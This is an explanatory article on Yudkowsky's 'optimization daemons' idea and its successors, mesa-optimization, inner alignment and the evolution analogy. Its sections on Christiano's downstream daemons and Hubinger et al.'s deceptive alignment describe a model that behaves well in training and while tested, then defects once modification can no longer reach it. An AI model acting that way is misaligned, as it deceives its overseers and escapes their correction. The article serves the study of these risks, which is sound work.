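# Optimization daemons: Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of optimizers that arise inside other optimizers

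## What is an optimization daemon, and what did Yudkowsky's page say?

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises inside a system because some other process has optimized that system very hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in *Optimization daemons*, a short encyclopedia page on Arbital that probably dates from 2016. His main example is the human species. Natural selection has no mind and cannot plan, but it produced humans, who plan and want many things besides passing on their genes. Yudkowsky worried that a process meant only to improve a component of an advanced AI system could similarly turn that component into an agent with its own aims. Researchers now mostly call the idea "mesa-optimization".

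### Some basic terms

An optimizer, as the word is used here, is a system that searches among possibilities for those that score high on some objective. LessWrong's *Optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the process as a search through a large space that hits small, improbable targets. An optimizer does not need a mind. A program that tries a million delivery routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer, and so is natural selection. Machine-learning engineers use the word more narrowly, for just one kind of optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network during training. *Let the Optimizers Optimize Themselves* (Lee and Lee, 2025), for example, treats an optimizer as a function that turns information about the network's errors into changes in its parameters.

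Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for one result over others. A process applies very little if it picks the better of two designs, and a great deal if it picks the best of a billion, makes a billion variants of the winner and repeats. After enough rounds, the winning design may look like nothing in the original batch.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A squirrel whose alarm call gets it killed but saves three siblings may leave more copies of its genes than one that keeps quiet.

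Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is a program with very many adjustable settings, or parameters. The training program runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the answers are bad. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. This update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step. The engineers choose the loss and the layout of the network, but they do not write the procedure the finished network follows, which invites the comparison with evolution. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, an essay on learned optimization, compares the two as outer selection processes, with evolution selecting organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness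 and gradient descent selecting networks by their loss.

### From genes to brains

Yudkowsky briefly describes how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection optimized DNA to build organisms that copied the DNA. For nearly all of the history of life, this produced bodies and reflexes. "In one case", according to the Arbital page, the pressure went far enough that the DNA specified a brain capable of "consequentialist optimization", which means foreseeing the results of possible actions and choosing an action for its result. Natural selection, itself an optimizer, had produced a second optimizer, the brain.

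At first, what the brain wanted matched what natural selection favored. Brains that drove their owners toward food, sex and the safety of children tended to leave descendants, which is how such brains came to exist. Because wants that led to reproduction in the environment of the time were enough, selection did not produce a brain that wanted reproductive success itself. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that no human before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, and that the brain doesn't check whether sex can lead to children before rewarding it with pleasure.

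Further selection on brains then had a side effect. The brains began to create ideas and pass them to one another, so that a hunter could learn in an afternoon what it had taken somebody else years to find out. Human abilities grew much faster than genes could change, and people soon lived in a world quite unlike the one that had shaped their desires. In that world the pursuit of those desires no longer tracked the copying of DNA reliably. Contraception is the plainest case. The desire for sex had not altered, but its link to children had. So on Yudkowsky's account nothing has to go wrong inside the brain at the moment when the two aims part. The goals can stay as they always were while the growth in ability breaks the correlation. (Critics dispute how far AI training resembles any of this, as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* does.)

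### The definition, and an AI that wants something like RAM

Yudkowsky generalizes from this one case. When heavy optimization pressure on a system "crystallizes it into an optimizer", he proposes calling the new optimizer a daemon of the previous system. A daemon is always a daemon of something else, as humans are of natural selection. He says the name applies especially when the new optimizer is powerful, more powerful than what produced it, or misaligned with it. Read strictly, though, his definition requires none of these. An optimizer that pursued exactly what its parent process selected for would still be a daemon, though a harmless one. Yudkowsky gives no test for when a system has become an optimizer, which leaves the boundaries of the concept rather vague.

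In Yudkowsky's AI example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, heavily optimizes one of its internal systems. A daemon arises in that system and suddenly takes over the whole AI. The daemon's goal is to maximize "something that had previously correlated with the amount of available RAM" (RAM is a computer's working memory).

Arbital offers no mechanism, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose the AGI repeatedly produces new versions of a component that solves subproblems, and keeps the ones that solve the most. Versions with more memory do better, and memory has always been plentiful when some counter in the operating system read high. A version that steered toward a high counter would then have scored about as well as one that steered toward good solutions, so selection would not have favored the second. Once such a component can plan, it can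 raise the counter directly, even if that brings no more memory or solutions. The example seems meant to show that a daemon's goal can be arbitrary, since this one pursues something that used to go along with RAM rather than RAM itself.

In this example the AGI does the optimizing, and no human is training anything. Yudkowsky writes of AGIs that apply powerful optimization internally and externally, and he does not want any of that optimization to turn into new optimizers, by accident or on purpose. He worries that a new optimizer might have misaligned goals and might also lack other safety properties of the old one, such as a working off switch.

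### Why human kindness is no reassurance

A hopeful reader could take the human case as good news. Natural selection doesn't act to reduce suffering, yet it produced humans, the daemons who invented anesthesia and animal shelters. If humans are kinder than the process that produced them, perhaps the next optimizer will be kinder than humans.

Yudkowsky's answer rests on the orthogonality thesis. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the announcement of the site's move, summarizes the thesis as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. On this view, an agent can be intelligent without being kind. Humans became humane (to the extent that they did) because of what happened to help a particular social ape leave descendants, and an AGI that optimizes its own components would select for something else. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the human case does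 not mean an AGI's optimization would be at all likely to produce something humane.

This blocks an inference from the human case but leaves open how likely a humane daemon would be, because the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how often a given process will produce them. To show that a humane daemon is improbable, one would also have to show that humane goals are a small part of what the process could produce and that nothing in the process favors them. Yudkowsky argues for neither on the Arbital page, and only advises readers who find his point hard to accept to stare at the thesis until it becomes intuitive.

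The hopeful reading is also suspect because it is humans who judge humans to be an improvement on natural selection. Yudkowsky hints at this when he calls the rise of humans wonderful "from a human standpoint". Any daemon would presumably approve of its own goals too. Measured by inclusive genetic fitness, the rise of humans looks like a loss of control, and in the AI case people would be the ones losing control.

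### Four conditions

Yudkowsky then requires that at least one of four conditions hold wherever any kind of optimization pressure is at work, including inside components that nobody thinks of as dangerous.

The simplest is that the pressure is too weak to create daemons. An engineer who tries twenty settings for a thermostat and keeps the best will not create a daemon. But Yudkowsky asks that the pressure be "knowably and reliably" too weak, which is much harder to establish. It would take some measure of optimization pressure and some idea of the level at which daemons begin to appear, and he supplies neither. He remarks that all systems at the time, around 2016, seemed to meet the condition except for the "knowably" part. Daemons seemed to be absent, but he did not claim that anyone could show why.

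Alternatively, the space of possible results could be too narrow to contain a daemon, however hard the optimizer searches. The system being optimized must not be Turing-complete (able, with enough memory and time, to carry out any computation a computer can) or a general-purpose program in some looser sense. Yudkowsky's example is a neural network with three layers, fewer than a trillion neurons and no recurrence, so signals pass through once without looping back. He thinks such a network will "probably" never produce a daemon. The likely reason is that planning takes many steps, each building on the last, and three layers allow very few. In practice, developers would have to give up the generality they are trying to build to meet this condition. A chatbot that writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back before answering already has the kind of loop that his example excludes.

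The third condition is that the AI would understand optimization, and the problem of daemons, well enough to avoid creating any mechanism outside itself that does cognitive reasoning. Asked to design software for a power grid, for instance, it would recognize that one candidate design had begun to plan, and discard it. A list of forbidden designs would be a poor substitute because of what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. If the rule excludes programs that store an explicit list of goals, a hard search will tend to find the closest design that has no such list and behaves in much the same way. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives the example of a smart mind that is told "no murder" and looks for the next best thing that nobody thought to disallow. Developers would also need some way to confirm that the AI understood the concept itself.

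Yudkowsky's last condition allows the AI to create other thinking systems, provided that these subagents share all of its goals and safety properties. He imagines an original AI that is low-impact (it avoids large side effects), can be aborted, works on limited tasks and optimizes only softly. In the stock example of soft or "mild" optimization, an AI told to paint one car pink does so and stops, without using the resources of the galaxy to perfect the job. If this AI makes a subagent to buy the paint, the subagent should also stop when it has enough, and the same shutdown button should stop them both. Yudkowsky adds that the subagents must not optimize too hard "in conjunction with the original AI". A thousand mild subagents could together produce optimization that is not mild. To satisfy the condition, an AI would have to build its own values and restraints into a new mind and check that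 the transfer had worked, the same task its human designers faced when they built it.

Human engineers can try to meet two of the conditions, weak optimization pressure and a narrow space of results, for any process they run. The other two apply only when the optimizing process is itself an AI with some understanding of what it is doing. Gradient descent has no such understanding, so it can't deliberately avoid producing a daemon. That leaves only weak pressure or narrow networks for ordinary neural network training, and the field has since moved away from both.

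### Where the idea came from

Arbital was a website that its founders envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia, with an emphasis on mathematics and AI alignment. Alexei Andreev, who built it with Yudkowsky and others, recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky pitched him the idea around the summer of 2014 and that he turned it down at first. The project ended in 2017, and the LessWrong team moved its public pages to their own site in February 2025. Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for Arbital. *By Likes*, an index of the old site, lists him as the author of the daemons page.

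The page's date is less certain than its authorship. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* says the page appeared "probably in 2016". This fits with two other sources. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates Arbital's alignment writing to about 2015 to 2017, and LessWrong's *Optimization daemons*, an older wiki entry, lists two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. Some copies of the page end with "Eli's personal notes", in which a reader called Eli, not Eliezer Yudkowsky, wonders how often a daemon will be more intelligent than the system that gave rise to it.

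The comparison between evolution and AI design is much older than the page. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, sent a message with the subject line "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and other speculative technology. The subject line played on "Friendly AI", a phrase Yudkowsky had coined in 2001. Dai began by asking, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" He reprinted the message much later in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

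Dai described genes, half in metaphor, as builders who hoped that their brains would stay friendly to them. Their first safeguard was hardwired desire, which birth control defeated. Their second was a set of mutually supporting beliefs, learned in childhood, that justified having children. The best of these that evolution produced was belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile. Dai argued that since the printing press, memes (ideas that spread from mind to mind) had evolved too fast for these safeguards to keep up, and whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility amid unprecedented wealth. A superintelligence could get around the desires its makers had wired into it just as easily, and might find their arguments for being kind to humans as silly as "fill the earth" sounds to a modern unbeliever.

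This differs slightly from Yudkowsky's story, although shared ideas are central to both. Yudkowsky thinks shared ideas make people more capable, so that their old goals lead somewhere new, while Dai thinks the ideas compete with genes and change what people consider worth doing. Dai therefore proposed keeping memes out by building a single superintelligence, or by stopping several from talking to each other, "especially about philosophy". Dai now thinks the message has aged well except for its last paragraph, which proposed this. One reader of the reprint doubted that memes were the explanation at all, because crowded, well-fed rodents in John Calhoun's experiments also bred less, even though rodents have no philosophy. Others replied that city dwellers may have more privacy than hunter-gatherers did, so crowding explains little.

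The message seems to have had almost no influence. Dai had largely forgotten it, and says MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. Dai remembers hearing people at a MIRI workshop talk about inner and outer alignment, and thinking this was new.

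## How did daemons become "mesa-optimization" and "inner alignment"?

In two posts from February 2017, Jessica Taylor kept Yudkowsky's picture of a capable AI that runs other thinking systems inside itself. She asked whether such an AI could keep those systems in check, and gave a different answer in each post.

### Rockets and immune systems

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (11 February 2017), Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that flies, but they might also fill it with robots that pursue alien goals.

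Taylor finds it odd that an agent would ever be in this position. The aliens are only a computation that the agent is running, so it isn't clear why it would learn more from aliens who think about rockets than from thinking about rockets itself. It could happen in a toy example where a rocket flies only if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns the design into a string that starts with 100 zeros. The agent can check whether a design works but can't find one that does. The aliens know two working designs and send a treacherous one. The agent accepts it because it prefers a treacherous rocket that flies to no working rocket. If it could access what the aliens know, it would ignore their message and choose a design itself. Taylor argues that an ideal agent should in principle have this access, since it is running the simulation.

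Twelve days later, in a second post, Taylor decided that this probably doesn't hold in general. Agents that use their resources as efficiently as possible will have daemons and will spend some of those resources on an "immune system" against them. An agent with a big plan divides it into subgoals and gives each one to a subagent, which divides it again, and the goal can get corrupted at every level.

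Taylor found some reassurance in an analogy with whales. Cancer can take over a whale, but a tumor can't gather food, and any other animal that lived as whales do would need its own defenses against cancer. Likewise, a daemon that took over an AI would have to guard against daemons too, so the problem need not put one set of goals at a disadvantage against another. Guarding against them could still take a lot of resources, though. Taylor imagined a world in which every level, from nations and cities down to individuals and the parts of their cells, faces 10 percent more security overhead from the level above. If the overhead multiplies, six levels add 77 percent. One reader doubted that a well-built mind would have the problem at all, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

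### Christiano's smallest circuit

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked about learning procedures instead of ideal agents. His *Open question* (2018) begins with someone searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relying on it. The search might return a daemon that predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors survive. Under other conditions, the daemon might make "predictions" that serve its own goals.

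Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a daemon. He suspected not, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a circuit that predicted well without that step would do the same job with fewer gates. He thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because real training strongly favors programs with short descriptions, and a short program can still do an enormous amount of computing. But he hoped that answering it would sharpen concepts such as "daemon". A proof looked difficult, since a daemon's scheming could be so thoroughly mixed with its useful work that no efficient procedure could separate them.

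In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai suggested that evolution had given people subgoals, such as tasty food and friends, because brains lacked the computing power to work out from scratch what genetic fitness required. A minimal circuit would also have limited computing power, so the smallest design might pursue useful subgoals directly and keep pursuing them in situations where they no longer helped.

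Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon wants something that causes the result training selects for, just as humans want sex, which leads to children. A downstream daemon wants something the result leads to, such as its own survival, so it produces the result to get it. His argument about circuits works only against downstream daemons, because only they use gates to decide whether to behave.

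He considered upstream daemons much more likely than downstream ones but also much easier to deal with. Developers can try the system in many situations similar to the ones they care about, find where its goal differs from theirs, and retrain it. A downstream daemon would pass such tests on purpose and wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Its behavior changes when it has enough power to seize control, which testers can hardly arrange in advance.

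Dai said that the Arbital page covers only upstream daemons. Christiano replied that people at MIRI usually imagined daemons that start upstream and become downstream as they improve. He found it hard to see why they were so pessimistic about testing in a wider range of cases unless they expected daemons to become downstream. Dai offered another reason for pessimism, which was that the tests might reveal a problem nobody knew how to fix, and less careful projects could take the lead in the meantime.

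Evan Hubinger worked on the circuit question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, and his *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that they can be. A program that behaves well only during training has to keep checking whether training is over. The check takes time, so one might hope to exclude such programs by penalizing computation. Hubinger argues that this can fail when the program itself has to learn. For example, a program might have to classify images for a huge variety of datasets, using the training data that comes with each one. A table of ready-made answers grows with each dataset, so eventually the smallest circuit may be one that trains a model on the spot and runs it. But the quickest search for a model doesn't necessarily find the one that runs fastest, and it might find a deceptive one.

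The answer holds only if there are tasks for which the smallest circuit learns on the spot, and at least one of them yields a deceptive model. A reader challenged the first condition, asking why a minimal circuit, which drops all unnecessary work, wouldn't also drop the learning and simply contain a good policy. Hubinger's counterexample was the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it seems hard to do better than something like gradient descent. The reader conceded that a table of answers would fail there but still expected clever heuristics to do better. Neither had a proof about what minimal circuits look like, so the post narrows Christiano's question without quite settling it.

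### A new vocabulary

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed the term "mesa-optimizer", hoping to replace the idea of "optimization daemons" altogether. They thought the older idea potentially misleading, partly because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and so made these optimizers sound like people. They give "mesa" as Greek for "below" and mean it as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above an optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below.

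*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimizer only if the search happens inside it and its objective is "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap holds water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

Hubinger defended this definition in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Filan pointed out that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior, so behavior might be easier to predict than internal structure. Hubinger replied that two networks can behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by following rules of thumb, and then act very differently elsewhere. Estimating which one training will produce requires knowing what each looks like inside and which design training tends to favor.

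The definition may be too strict. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans, the standard example, would not qualify because they do most of their optimizing implicitly. Even Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to coherently pursue an unsafe goal, which is the behavior that worries them.

If training produces a network that searches, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the score by which it selects. The mesa-optimizer is the network, and the mesa-objective is the score that the network uses in its own search. Programmers specify the base objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that worked. The paper writes the relationship like this:

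θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π stands for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), E for the expected value and θ, as before, for the network's parameters. The left-hand expression describes training, which chooses the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The right-hand one describes a network that chooses whichever policy does best on its mesa-objective. Training evaluates only the policy, so it can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy. Suppose a network is rewarded for lighting a lamp, and the only way to light it is to press a button, which always turns it on ten seconds later. A network whose mesa-objective is light and one whose mesa-objective is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can.

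These definitions divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the designers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A company that rewards a chatbot for pleasing users, when it wants the chatbot to tell them the truth, has an outer alignment problem. If the company fixed the reward, the chatbot could still learn to pursue a different objective, which would be an inner alignment problem.

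The paper also changed what was doing the optimizing. In Arbital's example it was an AGI, and a daemon in one of its components took over. In February 2019, *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning, was still discussing agents with parts that "can work at cross purposes". Hubinger and colleagues usually have in mind a simple training algorithm, which doesn't choose to create anything. They also warn that a mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, not a subagent that emerges inside it. It doesn't have to take over the system, because it already chooses the system's actions. Since ordinary training produces it, the problem could arise while people are building the first AGI, before any AGI exists to optimize its own parts.

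### Red doors and dusty floors

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. Then the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the door. It may also find its way, just as skillfully, to a red object, in which case its abilities have carried over to the new maze and the intended goal has not. (It could also just get lost, which would be an ordinary failure to generalize.)

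The paper uses cleaning robots to illustrate several ways this can happen. One robot wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well in training, but given the chance it would scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to get some, until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil from a potted plant instead. These correspond closely to Christiano's upstream and downstream daemons, since sweeping causes a clean floor, while the second robot cleans the floor to collect dust. A third, stranger robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that picking up dirt destroys it, so it would stop being useful once it understood the world better.

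Filan asked Hubinger, in effect, why developers couldn't keep training a system after release so that it never faces inputs outside its training data. Hubinger answered that the system still has to generalize to each new input, and that training can correct it only after it has acted. That is fine for most mistakes, but Hubinger was concerned about actions so bad that nobody could recover from them.

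### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying kind of pseudo-alignment in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the base objective during training only as a means to a different goal. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can alter the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows these facts can therefore reach B more often by pretending to want A during training.

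Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model must meet three conditions before it would do this:

- Its goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B.
- It must know that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because the model itself does something to escape it. If the threat were permanent, waiting would gain it nothing.

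The paper treats whether a model could meet these conditions and how likely it is to do so as separate questions. It suggests that a model could learn about its own training during ordinary work. For instance, a system that forecasts technology shares might receive data about current AI and infer its own situation.

Deception would also make a model harder to correct through training. Once the model does exactly what training rewards, its real goal has almost no effect on its score, so training does little to change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this "crystallizing", the word Yudkowsky had used for the emergence of a daemon. All of this was theory in 2019. They wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

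### When does it pay to search?

Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, and strong programs look ahead. The paper turns this contrast into a small model of when training will favor a mesa-optimizer. Training has a total amount of optimization P to spend, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of remaining possibilities in half. It can spend this on tuning the network's responses in advance or on making the network able to search for itself. A network that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) to produce. The rest, P − f(x), goes into tuning, spread over N distinct situations. The best amount of search is then

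x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

The tuning has to cover all N situations, while a network that searches can apply all x bits to its current situation.

The paper gives no numbers, so this example assumes P = 1000 and f(x) = x². The derivative, 1 − 2x/N, is zero when x = N/2. Training can't use more than P, so x can't exceed √1000, or about 31.6.

| Distinct situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
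|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search adds almost nothing with two situations, but with sixty it supplies nearly all of the total, which is almost double what it would be without search. Above about 63 situations, the whole budget goes into making the network search.

The smooth rise comes from choosing f(x) = x². If f increased by the same amount c with every bit of search, the best amount of search would jump from none when N is below c to as much as possible when N is above it. In both cases more variety favors more search, but the model can't predict where a real system would fall without a realistic f, which nobody has measured.

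Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are questionable. The model assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, but in real tasks a lesson from one situation often helps in another, so the same amount of tuning achieves more. N is vague because there are many ways to divide an environment into situations. The model also assumes that the effort needed to produce a searching network doesn't depend on N, and in practice the computing power available to the network will limit x. Another assumption is that training finds the best mixture. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it could miss a good search procedure if half of one was no use. The formula also has no term for the mesa-objective, so it applies equally to a network that searches for doors and one that searches for red things.

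## Does human evolution show that trained AI systems will acquire goals of their own?

Human evolution is the only known case in which a process with no foresight produced a general planner, so people who worry about AI often cite it. They use it to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a process can select strongly for one result and produce an optimizer that pursues another. A stronger claim is that AI training will probably do the same. The strongest is that the mismatch will appear suddenly, when an AI's abilities jump.

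Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than that trained AI systems could acquire goals of their own. They call their comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, goes further and predicts a sudden break, which he calls the "sharp left turn". *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between the LessWrong writers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Jacob Cannell, quotes his argument. Apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they did not start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects an AI's good behavior to prove equally shallow "in the same stroke" that its capabilities leap forward.

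### Bear fat and ice cream

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They use evolution mainly to argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Soares gave a short version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but then they invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small at first and grew large after "a technological upgrade".

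The book also imagines aliens who know that human taste evolved to seek energy. They might reasonably predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt, but they would be much less likely to predict ice cream, let alone sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost no energy.

These examples alone don't establish the book's conclusion, and Yudkowsky and Soares add other premises. Some flaws in an AI's goals may stay hidden until it has reflected on them or built other AIs, and engineers couldn't repair those flaws before noticing them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the analogy as a cautionary tale, which seems about right. According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, part of the book's online supplement, the chapter covers the differences between gradient descent and natural selection. Some readers thought it covered them in too little detail.

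AI training differs considerably from natural selection, which was not an attempt to make creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test an AI in thousands of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and can adjust it throughout training. They can also partly inspect its internal workings and train it not to seek power. Selective breeding might therefore be a better comparison, since a dog breeder observes the puppies and chooses the friendly ones. But an AI, unlike a dog, might one day have far more options than it had in any test, and testers would struggle to convince a clever system that it could already seize control. Developers' tools make a bad outcome less likely, but it is unclear by how much.

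### Why people feel hunger instead of a wish for fitness

Natural selection made people care about proxies for reproductive success, things that usually went along with it, such as food, friends and avoiding pain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, as Wei Dai had, that this saved computation. Many generations of selection had already built in the desire to eat, so each brain could focus on finding food instead of working out that eating helps reproduction. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later before trying to avoid it.

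A proxy saves effort only while its link to the real objective is fairly stable, but the link needn't be perfect. A creature with a slightly wrong goal and good plans can outcompete one with the right goal and poor plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward proxies to grow in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies are available. Penalizing a model for long computations might discourage search, but it could also increase the pressure on any model that still searches to use a proxy as its goal.

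Early humans also could not have learned from anything they saw or heard that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. A brain that wanted genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of all this, which would have taken a lot of genetic information to specify. Hunger and pain take much less because they relate directly to what the body senses. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, makes a similar point about ancestors who were about as clever as squirrels. They could not understand chemistry or metabolism, so selection had to work with urges that such animals could have.

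### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

The argument about DNA applies poorly to a language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value before its developers start rewarding it for good behavior. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here. Natural selection changes DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly.

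A language model already has some concept of human values while training is still shaping what it pursues, so training could attach the model's goal to that concept. Natural selection never had that option, because people learned about genetic fitness long after selection had shaped their appetites. One objection is that knowledge doesn't create desire, since people who know about genetic fitness still want ice cream, but this objection doesn't account for the difference in timing.

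Training might also attach the goal to something else. The model has read about examiners and approval too, and "do what people value" and "do what the grader likes" may earn the same reward on nearly every training example. The model's wide reading doesn't solve the problem of the lamp and its button, in which training can't tell two goals apart. Proxies may also save effort here, wherever working out what people really want is harder than following a rule of thumb. It is therefore possible for training to produce a model that wants what its developers want, although it was almost impossible for natural selection to produce a creature that wanted fitness. Training could still fail, but the human case is little evidence of how often it would.

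Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that contraception isn't an example of a trained system misbehaving in new surroundings. Every brain learns from birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two systems with the same design and different training than like one trained system moved to new surroundings. Pope therefore thinks the way a person's values develop within one lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is.

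A related difference is that a genome has to work for every child who carries it, whatever that child's upbringing, and can hardly specify an abstract goal for the adult. Developers would face the same difficulty if they could choose only a network's layout and learning rule, but they train the actual network. Pope's objection isn't entirely comforting, though. If values depend so heavily on the details of training, they could change whenever developers train a more capable model on new data by a new method.

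### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that this makes humans a triumph of alignment. He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of the relevant genes, and by this measure humans do more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape. He would count extinction as a real failure. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He acknowledges that humans could not have observed their own extinction, but says they could have found traces of another intelligent species that died out.

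Benson-Tilsen replied that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large numbers as such. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. If the environment limits the species' numbers, A will spread and B will disappear, even if A eventually drives the species extinct. Cannell answered that groups and species also compete, which limits genes like A. Benson-Tilsen thinks this competition is real but accounts for very little of the selection that shaped humans.

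They also disagreed about what people are trying to do. In their dialogue, Benson-Tilsen pointed out that few men are keen to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many more children. Cannell replied that a few men go to great lengths to do this, some illegally, and that in many species most individuals never reproduce anyway. Natural selection does not distinguish between an animal that died young and one that chose to stay childless.

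It does matter to the question about AI, which concerns what the new optimizer wants. Suppose somebody offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as widely as possible. A being that wanted only genetic fitness would accept at once, but almost everyone would refuse. People care about their children, but few would stop loving a child who somehow no longer had a genome. Benson-Tilsen doesn't count population growth as evidence that humans want genetic fitness, because medicine and farming help people with almost any goals survive.

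Benson-Tilsen no longer thinks it makes much sense to call humans "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution has no plans or preferences about the future that they could violate. He proposed the term "selection-misalignment" instead, meaning that a process selected for one thing and produced a planner that tries to get another. This weaker claim is enough for the argument that trained AI systems could acquire goals of their own.

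Cannell is optimistic about AI because he expects a large population of AIs to even out its failures, much as the human species can do well on fitness even if many individual people care nothing for it. He accepts that the comparison fails if one AI suddenly takes over, which he likens to a medieval person gaining control of the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, which by his own account would leave a high risk of disaster.

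### Was fitness ever the target?

Another objection is that fitness is a measure of the strength of selection, not its target. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths survived better than light ones because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths did better again. Selection had reversed direction, although a biologist would say that it favored "fitness" throughout. In some bacteria, selection moves in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Making the poison then wastes energy, and once the bacteria stop making it, so does making the antidote. When no bacteria are protected, making the poison becomes an advantage again.

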